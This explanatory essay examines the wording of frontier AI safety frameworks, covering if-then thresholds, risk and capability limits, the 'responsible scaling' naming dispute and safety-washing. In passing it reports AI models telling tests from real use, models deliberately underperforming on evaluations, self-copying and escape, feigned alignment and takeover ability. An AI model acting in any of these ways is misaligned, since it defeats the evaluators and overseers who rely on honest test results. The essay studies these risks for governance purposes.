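# Risk-threshold language in frontier AI safety frameworks

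## What frontier safety frameworks are and why their wording is disputed

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out how it will judge whether its most capable models could cause severe harm, and what it will do about any that could. Such harms include a model helping a terrorist build a biological weapon, automating attacks on critical infrastructure, or speeding up AI research past the point where people can manage the results. Anthropic calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, listed twelve companies with such a document in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The other nine were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI.

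Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily, and most risk management in the field is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey that more than 100 independent experts helped guide. Legislators have nonetheless begun to build on the frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The meaning of the wording matters more now that the law uses a vocabulary that a handful of people developed in 2023 for voluntary use.

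### The if-then rule

Most of these documents share one basic rule, which Holden Karnofsky states in its simplest form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release or development until they are. Karnofsky helped METR define the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, so he is not a neutral observer.

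Karnofsky applies the rule to the worry that a model could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons of mass destruction. The developer picks a "tripwire", here the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, Karnofsky roughly defines this person as having a college education, no deep relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and a substantial chance as, for instance, more than 10 percent. Once a model has the tripwire ability, the developer must ensure that determined users reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who holds them can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions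 should not release the model or even store it.

Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect the dangerous ability next year and people who never expect it can agree to the same rule. The sceptics think the rule will require little beyond some testing.

It is hard to test whether a model has crossed a tripwire. The decisive experiment would be to give novices a laboratory, the model and a weapon to build, and nobody can run that. Testers use substitutes, most often tests that are strictly easier than the real task, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to be much use to a weapons project, but a model that does well may or may not be, so this approach suits weak models better than strong ones. Developers can compensate by leaving a buffer, which means acting when tests suggest that a model is near the tripwire instead of waiting for proof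 that it has crossed it.

### From METR's proposal to the Seoul commitments

METR, at that time called ARC Evals, set out the idea in September 2023 in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). On its definition, an RSP specifies what level of AI ability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying models or making them more capable until the protections improve. METR asked for five components:

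- limits, meaning the observations that would show further scaling to be unsafe
- protections that are necessary to contain the danger
- evaluation procedures that catch early warning signs
- a response, including readiness to pause
- accountability, so that others can verify that the developer is doing what it promised

METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and called the science of testing for catastrophic risks very new. A month later, after some readers had worried that its page offered responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a substitute for regulation, METR edited the page to say that they were not. METR also wrote that a company might continue scaling if it judged the risks from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, provided it told its employees, its board and the government explicitly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

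Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier, on 19 September, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. Anthropic's announcement wrote of "large scale devastation" and said the system implicitly required the company to pause training if safety work fell behind, but it also assured customers that nothing would disrupt its products and likened the policy to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a launch. OpenAI followed later in 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) set out DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm.

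Governments took up the language the same month, when the UK and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had signed up to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It would go ahead with a model only if it judged that the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, was below those thresholds, and in the extreme would not develop or deploy the model at all. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, welcomed these "red lines" in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), where the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany the pledge.

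The pledge refers to "intolerable" risk, but signatories may define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or other factors. A company can therefore keep the pledge without quantifying the risk it finds intolerable. Ten of the sixteen companies appear on METR's December 2025 list of companies with a framework. IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai do not.

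### Limits on ability and limits on harm

A sign on a road bridge might set a weight limit of 20 tonnes. Anyone with a weighing station can check a truck against that limit, and two inspectors will get the same answer. The sign may be based on a different kind of limit, for example that the chance of the bridge collapsing and killing someone should stay below one in a million per year. An engineer can't measure that chance directly and has to estimate it from the strength of the steel, the traffic, the share of drivers who ignore the sign and how many people are likely to be on the bridge when it collapses.

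A *capability threshold* is a level of model ability that is meant to trigger stronger safeguards. A *risk threshold* is a limit on expected harm, stated as how likely and how severe the harm is. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between two such limits, many industries require operators to reduce risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

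AI companies did not appear to have limits of this kind in 2024. As far as Koessler and colleagues could tell, companies mostly asked whether a model's capabilities might lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. OpenAI's terminology obscured this by using "risk thresholds" to mean limits on capabilities.

The difference matters because expected harm depends not only on what a model can do but also on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. Karnofsky gives the example of DNA synthesis, where tight enough controls might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice. Companies could set risk thresholds directly, but estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, and a company that has to stay below a number has a reason to produce a low estimate. On the other hand, fixing the number in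 advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then decide mainly by capability. Some companies now make claims about risk as well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, states that expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing aims that their makers did not intend) is "low".

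A *safeguard*, or mitigation, makes harm less likely or less severe once a model has a dangerous ability. Examples include monitoring users and guarding the model's weights. A framework may allow a more capable model once safeguards are strengthened, just as a bridge can carry a heavier truck once builders add girders. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. *Acceptable risk* is the residual risk that the decision-maker is willing to run, though the term doesn't specify who decides.

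*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose. If a similarly capable model is already available without safeguards, releasing another adds little risk, since people who would misuse the new model would have used the existing one anyway, but the total risk may still be severe.

A *tier* is one step on a graded scale, with its own safeguards, as in Anthropic's levels. Limits on risk and limits on capability are easily confused. For example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR excerpts, calls for companies to define "systemic risk tiers" in terms of model capabilities.

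### The dispute

Critics hold that this vocabulary makes catastrophe sound like routine administration. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), a reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attacks the underlying premise that developers can bring AI risks down to "acceptable levels via operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate. The introductory site AISafety.info records further objections, that the policies relieve the pressure for regulation and amount to a promissory note. Some critics also speak of safety-washing or reject the name "responsible scaling". Defenders reply that the vocabulary turns vague worry into rules that outsiders can check. METR argued that a company adopting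 a responsible scaling policy (RSP) has to move "from broad caution-oriented principles to specific commitments". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), complained that campaigners for a pause in AI development had no coherent policy to offer, whereas making further scaling depend on test results was a concrete one. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, valued commitments because they help outsiders predict what AI companies will do.

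The dispute over wording involves three questions: whether the wording falsely reassures readers, whether it binds the companies, and whether it sets a measurable threshold. The answers can differ. A company could measure a model's ability precisely and then ignore the result. It could also adopt a very vague threshold and still bind itself, by promising to stop whenever it cannot rule out having crossed that threshold. And a threshold that is both measurable and binding might still leave the public calmer than the facts warrant.

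Measurement has the clearest standard. The Seoul signatories accepted that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. The evidence comes from the frameworks, systematic reviews of them and companies' test reports, and some of it is already unfavourable. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Measurement may still be possible, but there is less reason to expect evaluators to agree when their verdicts depend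 more on judgement.

A single version of a framework shows only what a company promised at the time. To judge whether the wording binds the company, one has to compare successive versions and look at what the company did when a model reached a threshold. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how Anthropic dropped the language that had implied a pause, and point out that an escape clause in a footnote had already made the earlier commitments conditional. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was revising its framework after a model came near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. A revision at such a moment may mean that a company is learning or that it is moving the threshold, and the timing alone does not show which. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused internal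 training, and had held back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This counts against the view that companies never stop for safety, but it does not establish that the framework's wording made OpenAI stop. SB 53 adds legal force, but the developer still writes the thresholds it must comply with.

To find out whether the wording wrongly reassures readers, researchers need to study readers, not just the documents. An experiment can give similar groups of people the same facts in different words and compare how worried they are afterwards. Fieldwork and history can add how such language has affected officials and engineers in other industries over many years, though the analogy may not hold for AI. Showing that the reassurance is wrong also requires an independent estimate of the danger, because calm readers are mistaken only if the danger is greater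 than they think. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that for AI. It will therefore be easier to show that wording changes how worried people are than to show that it leaves them less worried than they should be.

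## The argument over the name "responsible scaling" and the charge of safety-washing

Within weeks of Anthropic's first policy, critics were examining what the phrase "responsible scaling" takes for granted, mostly on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write. elifland's topic page there, *Responsible Scaling Policies* (2023), lists five posts from October 2023. Three defend the policies. They were written by Evan Hubinger, who had helped to draft Anthropic's policy; Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the idea's "intellectual content and design"; and Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president.

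### What the name takes for granted

Habryka and Greenblatt (2023) debated the issue in a written dialogue, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* Oliver Habryka thought the name falsely suggested that acting responsibly with AI is mainly a matter of how fast a company scales, that it is clearly possible to scale responsibly, and that an AI company should keep scaling by default. (METR uses "scaling" here for any increase in AI capabilities beyond what has existed before, including gains from better tools, prompting and fine-tuning.) Habryka quoted James Payor, who had written on Twitter that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] Scaling Policy" would be more honest. Payor liked much of the content, but the name implied to him that there was no reason to just stop, and he thought its presumptions looked deliberate, as if meant to make a halt harder to coordinate.

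The argument against the name is that "responsible scaling" presupposes that people can scale AI responsibly, just as "responsible drinking" presupposes that people can drink responsibly. Whether anyone can responsibly build AI far more capable than today's is disputed. The policy's tests are supposed to settle that question with evidence, but the name already assumes that the answer is yes.

One reply is that the documents leave the question open even if the name does not. METR wrote that some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, would need protections very far from what anyone could achieve at the time, and that a developer might commit to pausing indefinitely if its models reached such capabilities. Ryan Greenblatt, the other party to the dialogue, agreed with Habryka that the name "invokes false stuff" but did not think this mattered very much, because he wanted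 a written policy that people could argue with. Habryka expected that most people would never read the policy and would take away only that these companies say they are being responsible.

The objection about the default is separate, and it applies to the rule itself as well as the name. Under a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company continues scaling until a test shows danger. That December, Zvi Mowshowitz discussed a proposal to reverse this default, under which developers would commit not to scale any further unless they really needed to, and would list in advance what would show the need. The two rules may lead to similar decisions when the tests are good, but when the tests are poor, only a company under the first rule keeps scaling. Since everyone agreed that the tests were poor, critics could reasonably say that the choice of default mattered more than the choice of thresholds,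 and that a name built on the word "scaling" obscured the fact that there was a choice.

In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger replies that an RSP differs less from a pause than it seems to. Anyone who wants a pause, as opposed to a permanent stop, must have some condition in mind for ending it, and can ask companies to write that condition into their policies. Even a full stop could take the form of an RSP whose thresholds are practically impossible to meet. He acknowledged that the default was partly a political choice, because companies and governments give up possible future gains more readily than gains they already have. His argument works when someone can state the condition and test for it, but if nobody can tell whether the condition holds, it works only if the policy also requires the company to stop when it is unsure.

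A smaller dispute concerned METR's definition of an RSP as specifying what level of AI capabilities a developer "is prepared to handle safely". Habryka objected that a policy can't specify this, because what a developer can handle is a matter of fact. Greenblatt suggested saying that the developer *claims* to be prepared, and Mowshowitz agreed, calling the point a nitpick but an important one. The added word would present readiness as the developer's opinion, which outsiders may dispute, rather than as an established fact.

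Critics of the name proposed several alternatives. Mowshowitz said he would accept "Scaling Policies", "AGI Scaling Policies" or "Conditional Pause Commitments". He himself used "responsible *deployment* policies", because no company had shown him anything close to a responsible policy on which models to train. Habryka had suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments", under which companies would state the conditions for stopping and resuming work on more powerful systems, and everyone else could criticise those conditions. Greenblatt thought this was a better term and a better concept, and roughly what RSPs were trying to be, except that it left out safeguards, which affect whether a pause is needed. He added "including Countermeasures" to the name, but conceded that the result was terrible. The word "pause" may also lead readers to expect a company to stop sooner than it has promised to.

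Christiano (2023), who supported responsible scaling policies (RSPs), saw arguments for and against the name. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, he wrote that it is good for developers to claim openly that they are acting responsibly, because they then have to defend the claim and lose face when they can't. He thought it bad if the word gave people a false sense of security, or looked like an attempt to. In his view, a very good RSP might cut the risk of catastrophe tenfold, which would still leave a lot of risk, and he found it reasonable to complain that private companies causing a 1 percent risk of extinction are not being "responsible". He concluded that the name might be wrong and that the substance mattered more.

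One commenter called even the tenfold figure wild, and estimated that a strong international treaty would lower the risk only from about 60 percent to 50 percent. Christiano replied that he had been assuming international regulation, and that a very good policy would force a much longer pause if the technical problem turned out to be extremely hard. They disagreed about how much risk would remain, and whether "responsible" is the right word depends more on that than on the document's wording. The same document might deserve the adjective if the remaining risk were one in a million, but would hardly deserve it if the risk were one in ten.

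### Campos's case from risk management

Siméon Campos made that missing figure the centre of his criticism, also in October 2023. He had spent some months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, above all nuclear power, and about ten months working on AI standards. He held that managing a risk means declaring an acceptable level beforehand and then showing that the risk is below it. RSPs set no such level. In his view, they therefore left out the core of risk management, while their name and tone suggested that companies had the risks under control.

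In the standard process, as Campos described it, an organisation first decides how likely and how severe a harm it will tolerate. It then searches systematically for ways harm could occur, estimates each one, makes changes until every estimate falls below the limit, continues monitoring, and reports to the people who bear the risk. He compared METR's components with ISO 31000, the international standard for general risk management, and identified three failings. First, the thresholds did not include likelihoods. Second, the components did not require companies to search comprehensively for risks, although nuclear accidents have tended to happen in ways engineers had not anticipated. Third, any company could invoke METR's exception for developers with more dangerous rivals, which Campos called the "white knight clause", because every leading developer believes it is the responsible one.

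Campos's best example was the word "unlikely". Anthropic's 2023 policy described a class of model as "unlikely to be able to persist in the real world" if it tried to copy itself and escape. Campos asked whether this meant one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. He doubted that Anthropic's staff could show it was below one in a thousand, and thought the other two figures alarming. If an "unlikely" event happens, nobody can say whether the company judged badly or had bad luck. One of METR's sample thresholds was the point at which most people with a life-sciences degree could, with a model's help, match specialists at developing a biological weapon. Campos asked why it specified most of them, and whether a tenth would be acceptable. Nobody could answer these questions without a stated limit on harm.

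Campos also argued that the policies were oversold. The general idea of an RSP could be very demanding while the policy a company published was weak, and defenders could always answer criticism of the published policy by pointing to the better one that was supposed to follow. Habryka made the same complaint and called it a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim and falls back on a safer one when challenged. He thought people kept confusing Anthropic's RSP, the only real one, with the ideal RSP that METR's staff had in mind. Campos asked for evidence that any industry had ever tightened its standards substantially within five years. He wrote that aviation had tightened its standards that much, but over decades and after many crashes.

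Among other remedies, he wanted to rename the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to open each one with a notice that the company could not show its measures were sufficient and did not recommend them as public policy. He argued that "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name if experts could not rule out a 1 percent chance of extinction. To support that figure, he reported asking forecasters and safety researchers around him about the yearly chance of extinction from a model at Anthropic's third safety level. Several answers were about 1 percent, and the highest reached 5 percent. This was an informal poll of acquaintances, so it is weak evidence.

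Campos's opponents mostly accepted his premises but denied that they settled the dispute. One supporter of RSPs replied that everybody already agreed the current policies were insufficient, and that the real question was whether having them would make stronger regulation easier or harder to pass. Christiano thought they would make it easier, and wrote that he would have had significant reservations if he had thought otherwise. This is a good answer to someone who wants to scrap the policies, but it does little to help a reader who took the word "responsible" to mean that they were sufficient.

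Campos's comparison with nuclear reactors raises a harder problem. American regulators can require that a reactor's design keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per year because engineers understand how reactors work and fail. Nobody understands large AI models that well, as Campos stressed, and he concluded that companies had not earned the right to call the risk acceptable. The same ignorance later led Koessler and colleagues to recommend deciding mainly by capability. As a first step, Campos proposed that an independent panel of forecasters and risk specialists estimate, for example, the yearly chance that a given state steals a model of a given level and that someone then uses it for an attack, and that the panel publish its methods. The estimates would be rough, but people could dispute them, which they cannot do with "unlikely".

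### What would show safety-washing

Several of these complaints come close to an accusation of bad faith, or "safetywashing", a term older than the policies. Greenwashing is the practice of making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. In *Safetywashing*, Adam Scholl (2022) proposed a counterpart for AI in July 2022, fourteen months before Anthropic's policy. He expected that as AI safety drew more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as more helpful to safety than they were. His example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general intelligence". He said he knew nothing about the company beyond its website. A commenter remembered hearing the term among AI ethics researchers in 2018, mostly on Twitter, so Scholl probably popularized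 it rather than inventing it.

The word has since spread to other targets. A few months after Scholl, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Beware safety washing*, warned against believing too easily that AI groups took safety seriously enough. *Safetywashing* (2024), a research paper that shares Scholl's title, applied the charge to the tests that researchers use. For instance, it examines whether scores on common truthfulness tests merely rise as models become more capable in general, in which case a better score would be little evidence of safety. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, said that when Anthropic rewrote its policy that year, it dropped a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself.

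Scholl thought greenwashing was sometimes useful and sometimes sincere. Hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and some of the people who put them up surely mean it. So showing that a policy reduces risk, or that the people who wrote it are sincere, is not enough to rebut a charge of safety-washing.

A deeper problem, according to a commenter on *Beware safety washing*, is that nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. With environmental claims, an investigator can compare a company's advertisements with its carbon emissions. A critic of an AI company can instead compare the impression the company gives with its own commitments, which doesn't require knowing the ideal policy. The critic would then have to show that the wording gives readers a stronger impression than the commitments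 support, that the speaker gains by it, and that the speaker either knew this or took no care to find out.

It is unclear whether the name "responsible scaling" meets these conditions by itself, but a gap between impression and commitment is plausible. One reader of Christiano's post predicted that the public would hear the phrase as an assurance that pushing ahead with AI was as safe as could be. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), written after months of helping to get such policies adopted, Karnofsky stated that sufficiently advanced AI would present enormous risks and, as the title indicates, that the world was not ready. Someone who knew only the phrase "responsible scaling" would hardly guess that one of its chief promoters believed this. However, both examples concern what readers might think, which nobody had measured in 2023.

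The speaker's gain is easier to establish. A company that sells AI profits from a reputation for responsibility, and the phrase reached politicians quickly. METR's page cites a speech by the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, and a press release from a California state senator, both discussing responsible scaling. But METR was not selling AI, and the other leading companies did not adopt the flattering name. OpenAI chose "Preparedness Framework" and Google DeepMind chose "Frontier Safety Framework", though those names also sound fairly positive.

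In September 2023 it was still possible to say that nobody had complained about the name. By the end of October, METR had edited its page after complaints that it might mislead, Christiano had conceded that the name might be wrong, and Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, had been defending the policies on the public forum where people were attacking the name. People at Anthropic therefore had the chance to notice the problem, and the company has kept the name ever since. That doesn't show that they wanted to mislead anyone, because renaming a document that others already cite has real drawbacks.

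The name alone is therefore grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove safety-washing. Whether it overstates a company's commitment depends on what the company does. If a company with a "responsible scaling policy" stopped scaling when its own test results required it to, few people would call the name dishonest.

### The case for a specific name and a stated threshold

The best defence of the name "RSP" was that it identified a particular kind of promise. This came up in May 2024, in the comments on a LessWrong post about the commitments that sixteen companies had just made in Seoul. One commenter wanted to call the whole class of documents "voluntary safety commitments" instead, since governments and the public should judge whether a company's scaling is responsible. Another also disliked "responsible", because it might suggest that the policies were sufficient, but thought the replacement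 was too broad, since companies can promise many things in the name of safety. In this commenter's view, an RSP covered the creation of models as well as their release. It set red lines in advance, including some beyond which the developer admitted that it did not know how to stay safe. It required the developer to publish a new policy for public scrutiny before going beyond what the old one covered, and to provide evidence that outsiders could check. A promise to spend enormous sums on security by 2026 would be welcome but would not be an RSP, because it sets no point at which to stop.

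Sceptics need that distinction as much as supporters do. Someone who thinks RSPs are too weak will find it hard to criticise them and praise a better kind of policy if both have the same vague name. The first commenter said he was convinced, but observed that no existing company policy met this definition, because in all of them the company's leaders decided for themselves when the safeguards were good enough. Loosening the definition to fit the existing policies would leave little more than voluntary commitments related to scaling.

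People immediately began using the name loosely. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* (2024) said the Seoul commitments amount to what Anthropic calls RSPs, although most of the signatories had yet to write a policy. A specific name helps outsiders only if people keep its meaning specific. A few months later, Karnofsky avoided the problem in his Carnegie Endowment paper by using "if-then commitments", which describes the rule without judging whoever adopts it. METR had also moved to "frontier AI safety policies" by 2025.

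People defend stated thresholds on the grounds that outsiders can check them, and that argument doesn't depend on any of these names. A promise to be careful is compatible with almost any conduct, so a company that states a threshold instead has less room to explain its conduct away afterwards. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, set a precise threshold for early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without help. The company listed a set of tasks, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, and put the threshold at half of the tasks. Anyone with the list and the results could see whether a model had reached it. One person who had helped to draft the method added that testers should spend about $1,000 of computing on each task, so that a model didn't fail just because the testers had made too little effort.

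Numbers like these also improve the criticism. The same person listed some complaints that would be useful: that a particular danger could arise before the model passes the tests, that the tests miss the ability they are meant to catch, or that Anthropic let computing power grow too much (fourfold) between rounds of testing. Nobody can make these objections to a statement of good intentions. Christiano called such a policy a focal point for debate and pressure. He put the chance at well over 90 percent that Anthropic's threshold for stronger safeguards would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe, though he described the tests as extremely rough.

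Thresholds can also change what happens inside a company. Greenblatt wanted written policies partly because they make it easier for employees to object, or to blow the whistle, when managers depart from them. Karnofsky argued that with a definite tripwire, test designers know what to test for and managers know what they must have ready and by when. He quoted Anthropic's statement that its security and safety teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level's requirements in time. This is a company's report about itself, but vaguer language would be unlikely to have the effect it describes.

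One commenter on Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* argued that precision can mislead too. The commenter feared that the demand for concrete proposals would give people "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself", and that they would measure what they knew how to measure and forget the rest. Hubinger had partly anticipated this. He argued that researchers could already test fairly reliably whether a model can do something dangerous if it tries, but not whether it *would* try. He therefore wanted every policy to include an explicitly empty space where the tests for models capable of taking over would eventually go.

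Several critics called Anthropic's policy an IOU because it put off defining its fourth safety level until models approached the third. Greenblatt gave about 60 percent odds that the company would define that level within two years if its models had not reached the third by then. Habryka considered the other 40 percent, in which the policy would have won Anthropic the support of safety researchers and then never materialised. At the start of 2025, a commenter looking back at Hubinger's post noted that the requirements for the fourth level were still missing. The commenter thought "pauses done right" was the wrong description of voluntary policies but might be roughly right for policies that governments enforce.

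Habryka also noticed that a threshold works as a permission. A company that promises to stop until it passes a certain test is also announcing that it will continue once it passes, which gives it every reason to find a way to pass. He doubted that any safety test could withstand that much commercial pressure. Greenblatt thought that good tests for the third and fourth levels were possible, even with models that deliberately underperform, and that evaluators could tell roughly when the risk of disaster passes 1 percent. But he agreed that the tests for when to resume were very tricky. The case for thresholds is therefore much stronger for deciding when to stop than for deciding when to resume.

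The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* (2025) goes further and asks what commitments people would have written in 2020 if they had thought of the idea then. Its hypothetical list includes pausing if an AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour or only pretends to share its makers' aims. According to the post, models have now done everything on the list or come close, so companies should pause. The argument is clearly weakened by the fact that the conditions were written afterwards and no company ever agreed to them. But if people's sense of what would be alarming really has shifted this much in five years, that is a reason to write thresholds down early and to notice when someone moves them.

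### Strategic polysemy

Habryka's motte-and-bailey complaint was about a single debate. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) offers a more general account of such ambiguity. A word is polysemous if it has two or more related meanings. Most polysemy is harmless, but it becomes strategic when a speaker exploits the meanings, for instance by letting a general audience hear the everyday sense while keeping a narrow technical sense in reserve for anyone who objects. The paper calls the misleading version "glosslighting", from *glossary* and *gaslight*. Most of its examples are words that make software sound human, such as "hallucination", which means a perception without a stimulus in psychiatry but a wrong output in AI development. Its example of "alignment" comes nearest to the language of the frameworks. The public takes the word to mean moral harmony between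 machines and people, but in practice engineers adjust a model to score well on a narrow proxy for human preferences.

This account does not require an intent to mislead, which makes it stricter than the usual charge of safety-washing. The test is whether the misunderstanding was foreseeable when someone chose a familiar word over a new one. The paper argues that caveats and footnotes do not excuse the choice when a word is virtually certain to mislead people outside the field. By that standard, METR's edits of October 2023 would not have been enough. But the standard may be too strict to follow in practice. The paper cites with approval the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in the 1970s advised programmers to give parts of their programs meaningless labels such as G0034. This is sensible for a subroutine, but legislators and journalists who have to discuss a policy need a name they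 can remember, and any memorable name will bring some everyday meaning with it.

In everyday use, "responsible" is a moral judgement on how someone behaves. METR uses "responsible scaling policy" (RSP) to mean a document with certain components, and a company can have one while its activities remain quite dangerous. A company might therefore benefit when the public hears the term as praise, then cite METR's definition when questioned.

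LaCroix and colleagues discuss neither "critical" nor "safety level", so this extends their test to new cases. "Critical" fits the test poorly. In ordinary speech a critical patient may die, so the everyday sense is, if anything, more frightening than the technical one. A model that reaches one of Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels may still go on sale once suitable safeguards are in place. A company that wanted to soothe people would have picked a milder word, although it might gain something from sounding vigilant. The bigger problem is that companies use the word for different things. In OpenAI's first framework, "critical" was the top rating, and the company was not to develop a model further if it still had that rating after safeguards. DeepMind's "critical" covers abilities that OpenAI rated "high". A reader who assumes the word means the same thing in both documents will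 be misled, but this looks like an innocent difference in usage that nobody seems to be in a position to exploit.

The charge of safety-washing applies better to the term "safety level". A buyer who hears that a car has a high safety level expects a safe car, but Anthropic's levels were, in the wording that Karnofsky quotes, thresholds of capability "that represent increasing potential risks". A model at level 3 was therefore more dangerous than one at level 2, yet an announcement that a model had reached AI Safety Level 3 could easily sound like an announcement that it had met a higher standard of safety. If anyone complained, Anthropic could point to the technical definition. In Anthropic's favour, the biosafety levels that it took as its model also use higher numbers for deadlier germs and stricter containment, and laboratory staff manage perfectly well with them. But laboratory staff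 are trained to use those levels, unlike newspaper readers. Even in the dialogue between Habryka and Greenblatt, one of them had to ask what levels 3 and 4 meant.

Critics of this vocabulary want different corrections. Habryka and Campos think it makes a real catastrophe sound manageable, much as Carol Cohn argued about the language of nuclear strategists. LaCroix and colleagues regard superintelligence as speculation sustained partly by loose language, and they think the same words feed both excitement and panic, to the industry's profit. Khlaaf likewise faulted Anthropic for dwelling on future catastrophes and neglecting the ordinary errors and misuse of today's chatbots. More accurate language would be more alarming in Habryka and Campos's view, but duller in the view of the other critics. Both groups could be right about particular words, but a finding that the frameworks leave readers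 calm would count as evidence of harm only on Habryka and Campos's view.

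## What the current documents say and who decides

In each framework, the decision to proceed with a model depends on a few phrases. Google DeepMind requires the risk to be "acceptable", OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" it, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained it. How tightly such a phrase binds a company depends on what triggers it, what the company must then do, who judges the result, and what an outsider could cite as a breach.

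The newest versions are Google DeepMind's 3.1 (April 2026) and Anthropic's 3.4 (July 2026). OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025 and is under revision, as Constantin reported. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, said the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices.

### How Google DeepMind arrives at "acceptable"

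Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company manages risk in five steps:

1. Identify risks. DeepMind has settled on four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a joint area for automated AI research and misalignment.
2. Assess the inherent risk, meaning what the model could do without safeguards, by testing it against capability levels in each area.
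3. Apply mitigations, which either protect the model's weights from theft or make the released model harder to misuse.
4. Assess the residual risk.
5. Make a "risk acceptance determination", which settles whether development or release may continue.

Besides its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), DeepMind now has Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and concern harm that is "significant" but not "severe". It does not quantify either term.

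If a model has reached none of these levels, DeepMind deems its risk acceptable, meaning that it treats the risk as acceptable whether or not it is. It does so because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause serious harm. That inference is reasonable if the tests are good and the four areas cover the real dangers. If the tests miss an ability, the model passes without anyone at DeepMind breaking a rule.

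A model that has reached a capability level for misuse must meet one condition on the security of its weights and another on its safeguards. The safeguards condition is circular, because DeepMind will deem the residual risk acceptable if it assesses that the safeguards have brought the risk "to an acceptable level". The glossary helps little, since it defines a safety case, the written argument that DeepMind requires at a CCL, as an argument that the risk has come down to an acceptable level. It also refers readers to the capability levels for what is acceptable, but those levels describe what a model can do without safeguards, so they cannot settle how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

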